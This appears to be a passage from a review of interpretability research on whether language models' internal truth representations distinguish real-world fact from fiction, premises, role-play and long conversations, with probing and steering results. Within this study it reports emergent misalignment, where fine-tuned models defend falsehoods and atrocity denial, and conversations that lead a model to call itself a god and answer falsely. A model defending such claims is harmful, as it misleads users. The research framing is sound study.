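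They also found more than one signal for truth. When they removed from the activations all the information a linear probe could use to tell true from false statements of one kind, probes for that kind fell to chance, but probes trained on the other kinds still worked on their own statements. Definitional, empirical and fictional truths also shared some directions. The separate signals could distinguish the real world from a story, but they could equally reflect subject matter, since statements about Frodo and statements about boiling water differ in many ways.

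### Fiction as neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about its subject. They tested 16 models with real statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated these names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers checked that the names matched nothing in reality or fiction.

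Ordinary probes often classified these sentences confidently as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. Their own method trains three probes, which separate true, false and neither from everything else, and reads every token in the sentence instead of only the last. It then turns the three scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(score for k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the three classes

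If the sentence about Staakess scored −1 for true, 0 for false and 2 for neither, the probabilities would be about 4, 11 and 84 per cent. This method beat the ordinary probes, especially on subjects that were not in its training data. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low for true without scoring high for false.

Because every name in the third class was invented, the new signal may show only that a name was absent from the model's training data. It is therefore little evidence about Holmes, whose name appears there many times. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* by adding fictional statements on the same three subjects. Their examples include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*,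 and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", from Roald Dahl. They labelled these as neither true nor false because they wanted to measure real-world truth, which matters most for claims about medicines.

That label is disputable, because on Russell's analysis a claim about a nonexistent city is false. But the dispute hardly affects the experiment, since the probes only had to separate true statements from all others.

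Dies and colleagues measured how stable a model's judgements about real facts are when unreal claims are treated as true. In the questioning version, they asked 21 models whether each true statement was true, false or neither, then asked again after placing 100 fictional or invented statements before the question. The retraction rate is the percentage of true statements accepted the first time that the model rejected the second time. The table gives the median rate across models.

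| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, spelt like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, spelt like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction, both correct and incorrect | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, correct only | 17% | 29% |

Invented names disrupted the models much more than familiar fiction did. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, which they measured roughly by the probability that a model gives to the key words in a statement. This probability was highest for real statements, lower for fiction and lowest for invented names. Spelling does not explain the result, because names with the letter patterns of fiction were at least as disruptive as those with the letter patterns of real places.

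It is less clear how familiarity has this effect. After 100 lines about places like Staakess, a model might expect the next unusual name to be invented too. It has less reason to expect this after lines about places like Bikini Bottom, because it can recognise where those names come from. The statements that models stopped treating as true fit this explanation. In 15 of the 21 models, they included rare words such as "nard", an aromatic plant, which a reader could take for another invention. In 10 models, they included ambiguous names such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as in Peru. If this explanation is right, the models drew a sensible conclusion from a strange prompt, and their grasp of the facts may not have changed.

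In the probing version, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to count only real truths as true, then retrained it with fictional or invented statements also labelled true. Retraction rates, the share of real truths that the probe stopped counting as true, stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicines and 8 per cent for word meanings. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from questioning, because that experiment changed what the model read, while this one changed only the probe's labels and left the activations the same. The low rates mean that researchers can redraw the probe's boundary to include fiction without losing many real truths.

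### What the two labellings show together

The same activations can support both ways of labelling fiction. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is correct according to its source, the world or a story, and −1 if it is not. The second is 1 for a real subject and −1 for a fictional one. If a positive score means true, a probe can reproduce Ying and colleagues' labelling by using the first number alone, or Dies and colleagues' by adding the two numbers and subtracting 1.

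| Statement | Activation | Fiction can be true | Only real truths are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Peter Pan can fly | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Peter Pan cannot fly | (−1, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| Peter Pan never existed | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

If real activations were like this, they would encode both whether a statement is true in its story and whether its subject is real. Published results strongly support the claim about truth in a story. Ying and colleagues separated true from false fictional statements with an AUROC above 0.95 in Llama 3.3 70B, and found similar patterns of transfer in a smaller Llama model.

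Support for the second half is weaker. Dies and colleagues also included Llama 3.3 70B among the 21 models they tested, but retraction rates cover only true statements about the real world. A probe that classified every statement as true would have a retraction rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that the original probe rejected fictional statements. The researchers would need to report how often it rejected statements like the one about Bikini Bottom.

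A probe that always rejected statements about fictional subjects might still not track real-world truth. In the last row of the table, "Peter Pan never existed" is true of the real world, but the probe rejects it because its subject is fictional. Such a probe would have learned to recognise correct statements about real subjects. To rule this out, researchers would need to include true statements that mention fictional things, such as "J. M. Barrie created Peter Pan", and false ones, such as "Peter Pan was born in London in 1890". The three topics that Dies and colleagues used include no such statements. Together, the two labellings make it plausible that models encode more than truth in a story, but they do not yet show that the extra information is about real-world truth.

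### Possible and impossible events

A probe might also recognise some fiction because the stories describe impossible things, such as a flying boy. James Michaelov and colleagues reported in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) that the probabilities models give to sentences do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. The words in a sentence can appear together often or rarely whether or not the event it describes is possible.

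Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in activations instead. They used four categories of sentence. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense. For each pair of categories, they used matched sentences to find a mean-difference direction, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. They then classified each new pair of sentences by checking which one lay further along that direction.

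In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on every pair of categories that could be tested. They also handled pairs of sentences chosen to mislead, on which sentence probability was systematically wrong. For example, a traveller is more likely than a microscope to have funded scientific research, but the word "microscope" is more closely associated with "scientific research". Results for smaller models were mixed.

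The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models grew larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable events from improbable ones. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find difficult, appeared last.

Lepori and colleagues then used three of these directions to predict how people would classify each sentence. For each prediction, they fitted a statistical model to people's judgements of all the other sentences. The table shows some predictions based on Google's Gemma 2 9B for whether sentences beginning "Someone is about to…" describe something possible.

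| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions capture both people's disagreement about staying awake for five days and their near agreement about clouds. They also appear to reflect different things. Position along the direction from probable to improbable tracked people's ratings of how likely an event was, while position from impossible to inconceivable tracked how easily people could picture it. The direction between improbable and impossible, which matters most for fantasy, correlated with several ratings and is harder to interpret.

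Something can be possible without existing. A detective could easily have lived in Baker Street, so to recognise "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as fiction, a model would need to have learned that Holmes never existed. The directions that Lepori and colleagues found could help a model recognise dragons as unreal, but not most of the characters in realistic novels.

People also choose words to show how firmly the evidence supports a claim. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models could do this. They inferred what the models represent from the models' answers, not their activations. In one of their stories, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others.

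The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right word 95.3 per cent of the time. Qwen2-7B did so 51.2 per cent of the time, and it got both versions of a story right only 2.4 per cent of the time. In almost every pair it got exactly one version right, which is what would happen if it chose the same word regardless of the story. All the models did better with "must" than with "may". In a second experiment with "know", "believe" and "doubt", they were better at reporting facts than beliefs. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the large gap between the smaller and larger ones suggests that these errors depend heavily on size.

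### Familiarity and existence

Most comparisons of real and unreal things also compare familiar names with unfamiliar ones. A model's training data contains a great deal about Paris and nothing about Staakess, so a probe could separate them by detecting how familiar each name is. To test whether a probe detects existence, researchers need examples of unreal things with familiar names and real things with unfamiliar ones.

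| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Paris | An obscure poet |
| Not real | Sherlock Holmes | Staakess |

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows how easily a model's familiarity with a name can be mistaken for information about whether the named thing exists. The method takes the difference between a model's activations for two prompts and finds the words that this difference makes more likely. For real people it found specific facts, such as alternating current for Nikola Tesla and radioactivity for Marie Curie. For invented names it found only fragments of the names themselves. The difference between real and invented names was less clear in the model's output, where the model predicted a specific height for the invented Mount Silverhorn almost as confidently as for Mount Cook, a real mountain in New Zealand.

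This difference in activations could warn researchers that a model is making something up. But it concerns whether the model has facts to recall, and a model has plenty of facts about Holmes. The same method would presumably find Watson and Baker Street, so Holmes would look more like Tesla than like an invented name. A measure of recall would then fail to distinguish a well-known fictional character from a real person, which is the distinction that matters here.

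Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two factors in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Before studying the effects of training models on false documents, they measured the original models. They compared real things, such as Princess Diana and penicillin, with well-known fictional ones, such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up names, such as the drug "tavoxidine". In one test, they gave the model text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

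Comparing real things with well-known fiction is informative because models know a lot about both. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3 per cent. Familiarity alone could not have produced those answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher real things scored than unreal ones. The last row comes from probes that Nutter and colleagues trained on unrelated factual statements and then applied to statements that something exists.

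| Comparison | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: real and well-known fictional | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Answers: real and made-up | 87.4 | 78.0 |
| Truth probe: real and made-up | 30.0 | 28.6 |

In Llama's answers, the gap between real and made-up things was 8.5 points smaller than the gap between real and well-known fictional things. Llama was therefore more likely to treat a made-up thing as real than a famous fictional one. Judging existence by familiarity would have produced the opposite result. Llama's pattern makes sense, because an unfamiliar name like tavoxidine could belong to a real drug, while anyone who knows *Star Wars* knows that the Millennium Falcon is fictional. In Qwen's answers, the gap for made-up things was slightly larger than the gap for fictional ones, by 2.6 points.

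The probes separated the groups less sharply than the models' answers did. In Qwen, they assigned an average probability of about 76 per cent to statements that real things exist and about 45 per cent to statements that made-up things exist. Nutter and colleagues also measured how well the probes ranked individual statements about real and unreal things, and found an AUROC of 0.84 in both models. This is well above chance even though the probes were trained on statements about other subjects, which suggests that a general truth direction carries some information about existence. But it is clearly below the scores above 0.95 that Ying and colleagues obtained on the kinds of statement their probes were trained on. Since the models can answer the question much more accurately than the probes, either the probes missed information in the activations or the models work out part of the answer only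 when asked.

None of these studies varies familiarity fully independently of existence, because none treats obscure real things as a separate group. The real examples that Nutter and colleagues give are well known. Dies and colleagues included some obscure towns and words, but grouped them with famous ones as real. A model could therefore pass every test described here by classifying famous fiction as fiction, other familiar things as real and everything else as uncertain.

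A better experiment would compare minor real poets with minor fictional ones whose names appear about equally often in the training text. The names would have to be rare, but the model would need to have learned something about each poet, because otherwise it would have no information about which ones had lived. If a probe trained on other subjects still scored "this poet existed" higher for the real poets, familiarity could not explain the difference.

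## Probes inside stories, arguments and role-play

Claims often appear within a novel, an argument or a performance that rests on certain assumptions. A probe that tracks real-world truth should score "Holmes existed" as false even inside a Holmes story, so several studies have tested how the surrounding text changes probe readings.

### Stated premises and characters' beliefs

In 2024 Schouten and colleagues tested whether probe readings depend on what a text asserts or on the model's existing knowledge. They used two sizes of Llama 2, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These models are now old. One set of prompts began with a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest day, followed by a premise labelled correct or incorrect, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and then a proposed answer. They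 applied the probe to the answer.

Suppose the premise supports the answer. If the model takes the text at face value, labelling the premise incorrect should not make the answer look more likely than it would with no premise. If the model relies on its own knowledge of where New York is, the label should make no difference. Write p₀ for the reading with no premise, p₊ for the reading when the text calls the premise correct, and p₋ for the reading when it calls the premise incorrect. For a supporting premise, Schouten and colleagues' two error scores are then:

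face-value error = max(p₋ − p₀, 0) ÷ (p₊ − p₀)

own-view error = |p₋ − p₊| ÷ (p₊ − p₀)

With invented readings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.55, the face-value error is 0.25 and the own-view error is 0.75, so this model's readings mostly follow what the text says. No model can score zero on both errors, because the two expectations conflict.

In Llama 2 7B, a mean-difference probe gave supported answers an average score of 0.49 with no premise, 0.71 with a premise labelled correct and 0.54 with one labelled incorrect. Labelling the premise incorrect cancelled most of its effect, although the premises were ordinary facts that the model had probably seen in training. Instruction tuning strengthened this tendency in OLMo's later layers. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own assessment.

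Their other results show that these readings were rough. An unrelated premise moved the same probe about 80 per cent as far as a relevant one. In prompts about a picture, the probe gave supported statements nearly the same score whether the text called the description correct (0.60) or incorrect (0.61). The model could not see any picture, so it had no knowledge of its own to rely on. The probe was more likely responding to related words, such as "water" in the description and "wet" in the statement.

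A story can also contain a second frame, when a character believes something that is false in the story. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both frames in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained two kinds of probe. One predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor would think it was true.

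They probed each attention head separately. Attention heads are the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Many heads across most of the network encoded what was true in the story. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. Some heads encoded both, so a probe on one of them could detect whether the character was right.

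The result for the character is the more impressive of the two. Both versions of Noor's story include the swap, so a probe could find what is true in the story by checking whether the statement names the milk mentioned last. To find what Noor believes, it would also need to take into account whether she saw the swap. But Mistral used the information about the character's belief poorly, answering 95 per cent of belief questions correctly when the character knew the facts and only 33 per cent when the character was mistaken.

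Newer models can usually say what a character knows, but many still fail to act on it when they play the character. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes containing something that a character could not hear or understand. Each scene had a counterpart that differed only in the hidden fact, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 models with public weights, characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they could not hear 72 points more often. Most of these models could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six commercial models rarely made the mistake, although changing the prompt format raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points.

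Noor's pitcher does not exist, so neither of Zhu and colleagues' probes measured truth about the real world. To measure that, researchers need a frame that contradicts a fact the model has learned.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that such frames can reverse a truth probe's readings. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes–no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied "Yes" or "No" as the assistant's reply, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a probe on these activations to separate correct replies from incorrect ones.

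In a preliminary experiment, researchers put a short exchange before the questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees by saying that it is not opposite day, and two examples follow, including one in which it says that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe separated correct and incorrect replies much less well after the announcement, and by the end of the examples it ranked the incorrect ones higher. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed its ranking. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions dropped from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, so it was following the instruction.

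The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the assistant ought to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on ordinary questions and opposite-day versions of them, labelling every reply by whether it was actually true. A probe that detected only the expected reply would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so training should favour a direction that tracks truth in both settings. They used this more robust probe in later experiments.

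They summarised its readings with a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct reply − score of the incorrect reply)

Suppose a set has two questions. The correct replies score 3 and 1, and the incorrect ones score −2 and −1, so the margin is (3 − (−2)) + (1 − (−1)) = 7. If a conversation changes the correct replies' scores to −1 and 0 and the incorrect ones' to 2 and 1, the margin becomes (−1 − 2) + (0 − 1) = −4. A negative margin means the probe scores the incorrect replies higher than the correct ones on average.

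Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which Shanahan and a colleague had published earlier, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian religious traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, as the table shows.

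| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on a debatable label, because Lampinen and colleagues counted the model's denials of conscious experience as correct. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and the reversal there was just as clear. The reversal also did not depend much on who had written the model's replies, since the readings reversed again when they gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it reply for itself.

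In another test, Gemma played two copies of a language model arguing about whether they are conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as it took each side in turn. The researchers also added a single exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the correct answers, but stayed negative. Changes this quick suggest that the model was adapting to a role, as Lampinen and colleagues conclude, rather than losing what it knew about chakras.

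Openly fictional text had much less effect. In two further tests, the user asks for a story, the assistant writes one, and the user then asks questions about its subject. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did. This is some of the best evidence that a model responds differently to claims made in earnest and claims made in fiction. However, it rests on only two stories, and the assistant's role also differs, since it writes the stories as an author but makes the claims itself in the conversations.

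The readings also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, though somewhat less strongly. They barely changed in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may be worse at using a long context. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal too, but it did little better than chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further.

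Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. They also read the activations after the reply had been supplied, so they could not easily check whether the activity they measured affects what the model says. Asking the questions might also change the role the model is playing.

### Personas from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came to a different conclusion in June. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They also built personas for fictional characters, including Sherlock Holmes, but their main results concern the historical ones.

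For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the persona would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They matched these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Both sets are false, so if playing Darwin raises the readings more for the accepted claims than for the rejected ones, the difference reflects Darwin's outlook rather than a general rise in readings for false statements.

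The researchers created the personas in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. They also gave the model up to 32 questions about the character's life, with first-person answers that didn't name the character. In another method, they fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers for each persona. In a more extensive method, character training, they wrote a short "constitution" describing the character's voice and outlook, and another model wrote answers that followed it. They trained the original model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it again on descriptions of itself written as the character.

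For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads a model to express harmful views on unrelated subjects. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They then tested it on 13 kinds of claim, from denials of historical atrocities to ordinary factual errors.

The researchers first checked whether Llama had taken on the personas, because a low probe reading would mean little if it had not. When Llama was given a prompt, all its answers to questions such as the character's name and birthplace were in character. After fine-tuning, 98.4 per cent were, and with the biographical answers alone, only about half were.

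Sturgeon and colleagues measured changes in encoded truth on a scale where false statements average 0 and true statements average 1. Training can change the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each retrained model. They also ran two tests of behavior. In one, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

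| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting did not move false claims into the range of true ones either. It changed the readings for every kind of statement, but it left the accepted claims higher relative to the rejected ones for all 15 personas. Prompted models also defended fewer of the accepted claims than fine-tuned models did. A prompt could therefore make Llama speak as Darwin without making it encode the aether as real.

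The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Darwin was modest and the prompt describes him that way, which could explain why the models withdrew claims in character, but not why they gave up so many more false claims than true ones. They defended 65 per cent of the claims that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted, 14 per cent of the false claims the persona would have accepted, and under 1 per cent of the false claims it would have rejected.

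The probe also predicted which claims a fine-tuned model would defend. The model defended claims that scored one standard deviation below average about 7 per cent of the time, and claims that scored one standard deviation above average about 27 per cent of the time. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

Character training had a greater effect, though its figure in the table is not strictly comparable with the other two because it measures how much more the accepted claims rose than the rejected ones, at layer 30. At layer 56 this difference was 0.20, compared with close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. When Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe instead of a new one, the difference after character training fell to 0.04. It rose to 0.39 when they kept the original direction but reset the scale using the trained model's own true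 and false statements. The change therefore seems to lie along the original truth direction, but its size depends heavily on the scale. The trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original.

Emergent misalignment produced the largest shift, but mainly for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 0.28 in the table is the average for these claims. Readings for the other 11 kinds of false claim rose by only 0.01 to 0.16. The shift for the atrocity claims was larger when measured with the original model's probe. The amount of training does not explain why emergent misalignment differs from role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another Llama model on 7,049 in-character examples for Ada Lovelace, the same number as the medical examples. The Lovelace model defended 3 per cent of its false claims, compared with 46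 per cent for a misaligned model given the same amount of training.

The behavior of the misaligned model is harder to interpret. It defended false claims of every kind at high rates, even ordinary factual errors, such as K2 being the tallest mountain, for which the probe readings had barely changed. It also defended falsehoods more often than truths (56 per cent against 35 per cent). Encoding the claims as true therefore cannot fully explain why the model defended them. The 56 per cent in the table covers all 13 kinds of claim, so it does not measure belief in atrocity denial.

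### Comparing the two results

A few turns about chakras reversed Gemma's probe readings, but Llama's readings for the aether stayed on the false side even after a detailed prompt to be Darwin. Von Klinski and colleagues tested both models and the newer Gemma 4 31B, and their results help explain the difference.

They used 15 personas whose views conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a phlogiston chemist and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each question they collected the model's ordinary, correct answer and the false answer it gave in character. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so a probe could no longer succeed by detecting differences between prompts, and the correct answer now broke character.

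On this test, the AUROC of existing probes in Llama ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the worst of them tended to rank the persona's false answers above the correct ones. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, adding examples in which instructions required a wrong answer. In one, the model was told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The new probe scored 0.976 in Llama and 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B. When a prompt described a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, the probe still scored the correct answer higher, so it was not tracking Nora's belief.

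The table sets out how the three studies differ.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Both of the large models, and Gemma 4 31B |
| Frame | Conversation of several turns | Persona prompt, biography or training | Short persona prompt |
| Claims tested | The subject of the conversation | Beliefs typical of the persona's time | Beliefs typical of the persona |
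| Place of reading | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | End of a statement in the user's message | End of the assistant's reply |
| Result | Readings reversed | Small shift from role-play | Readings held with the new probe |

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, since von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings had reversed. The difference in scoring does not explain much either. Lampinen and colleagues compared true and false replies to the same question, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far false claims moved on a fixed scale. A reversal like the one after the chakras conversation would normally show up on that scale too, because the accepted falsehoods would rise a lot or the truths that the persona would have rejected would fall. Sturgeon and colleagues found neither change under prompting or ordinary fine-tuning.

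Conversation length alone does not explain these results. Opposite day changed the readings in only three exchanges, the two-sided argument changed them from one message to the next, and whole science fiction stories had little effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also gave their model up to 32 first-person answers and found no general reversal. A long conversation could still matter because it gives a model more opportunities to commit to a claim.

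The location of the probed text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, as something another person says to Darwin, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own reply. A model could encode the two differently, since it may not treat what the user says as part of its role. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. But the appendix they cite for this describes a different check, in which they retrained the probes, so the claim has little published support.

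Von Klinski and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their probe read the assistant's own reply and still ranked the truth higher. Reading there therefore does not by itself cause a reversal. The exact token does matter. A probe trained on plain statements scored 0.607 at the last token of the answer and 0.898 at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Lampinen and colleagues read the word "Yes" or "No", and nobody has reported how their conversations affect readings at the end of the turn. The layer can matter as well. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, trained on bare text, was no better than chance on chat-formatted statements in Llama's layers 24 to 30 but scored 0.92 at layer 56, so their results from the later layer deserve more weight.

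The most plausible remaining explanation is that the readings shift when the text asserts the particular claims being tested. In the chakras conversation, the model repeatedly asserts the ideas that the questions are about. A prompt describing Darwin does not mention the aether, and the biographical answers are about his life. Schouten and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their probes largely classified stated premises as true, especially after instruction tuning. It would also explain why the readings for general facts stayed correct in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, which had not mentioned sound in space. Stories do state their claims, but as fiction, and they moved the readings much less.

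The other remaining explanation is that the probes differ. Lampinen and colleagues made their probe robust to opposite day, and von Klinski and colleagues made theirs robust to orders to answer wrongly. But a probe that ignores one kind of instruction may still respond to something else that usually accompanies truth, such as agreement with what the assistant has already said. If so, the conversations would have reversed the probe's readings without reversing whatever the model encodes about the real world.

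Von Klinski and colleagues' probe seems to have a related weakness with fictional personas. The lowest score in every model came from a fictional persona, and in Gemma 3 27B the probe scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard, compared with 0.925 for the phlogiston chemist. The researchers suggest that a model's training text describes these fictional worlds so fully that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. The chemist is also mistaken about the world he lives in, whereas the wizard is right about his. The wizard's claim that a winged horse is a living animal has truth in a frame, so a probe that partly tracks truth in a frame would have trouble marking it as false.

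Von Klinski and colleagues left long conversations to later work, so no one has tested the two explanations against each other. Researchers could do so by replaying a conversation in which Gemma 3 27B, speaking as a Victorian physicist, argues at length for the aether, and applying both probes to the same tokens. If only Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed, the probe would probably be at fault. If both reversed, researchers could present the same exchange as a scene from a novel and check whether the readings returned to normal.

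## Intervening on activations, and acting on what is real

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose one layer passes on two numbers that usually rise and fall together, and later layers use only the first. A probe could read perfectly from the second number whether a statement is true, but changing that number would leave every answer the same. Mistral-7B's activations, for example, encoded what a character, Noor the barista, believed about her milk, yet the model got most questions about characters with false beliefs wrong.

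### Steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues compared steering along general and specific truth directions. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on every kind of statement and lie together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. To find the specific ones, they then trained a separate probe on each kind of statement. Each of these probes could only pick up the truth signal left for that kind.

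They added these directions at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how far steering changed this quantity:

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally four times as likely as the wrong one, the increase would make it about 4.2 times as likely, and the decrease about 3.7 times. The effects were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer strongly, so steering adjusted the model's confidence more than it corrected mistakes.

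The general direction may have performed poorly because it is only a by-product of several specific signals. This explanation fits the result for the sycophancy direction, which lowered performance even more. A mixture that included sycophancy would do some of the same damage on factual questions.

Alternatively, the model may use the general direction in a way that this test could not detect. The researchers added the same amount to the activations whether scoring the correct answer or the wrong one. If the direction records how true a statement is, this would make both answers look truer without favoring the correct one. Marks and Tegmark's test, in which steering changes how a model labels a particular statement, would be fairer. But the specific directions helped slightly despite the same limitation, so the by-product explanation seems somewhat more likely.

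Schouten and colleagues steered individual premises in Llama 2 13B by moving their activations towards the false side of a truth direction, then measured where the proposed answer fell along the same direction. In their question about New York's shortest day, for example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". Steering premises like this one lowered the readings for supported answers by up to about ten percentage points and raised those for contradicted answers.

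The rise suggests that the model uses the premise's position along the direction to work out what follows from it. If the change had simply spread from the premise to the words after it, both kinds of answer should have moved towards false. However, the experiment measured a later probe reading, not what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how much this process affects the model's answers.

The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma just before it answered yes–no questions. Steering along their direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but it made "No" more likely after the one about chakras.

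This steering used a different direction, found at an earlier token, so it does not explain the reversed probe readings from the same conversations. But the result is a problem for anyone who tests a direction on short prompts and then relies on it in long conversations.

### Steering a character's belief

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B uses its information about what characters believe. They steered the attention heads whose probes had been most accurate, trying several directions. One pointed towards statements the character believes, and another away from statements that are true in the story. A combined direction pointed towards statements the character believes but that are false in the story. The table shows the share of belief questions answered correctly. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model got both versions right.

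| Direction added | Character knows the facts | Character is mistaken | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from the story's facts | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Combined | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering only towards the character's belief made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the facts overpowered its representation of the belief. The combined direction doubled accuracy on mistaken characters but reduced it on informed ones.

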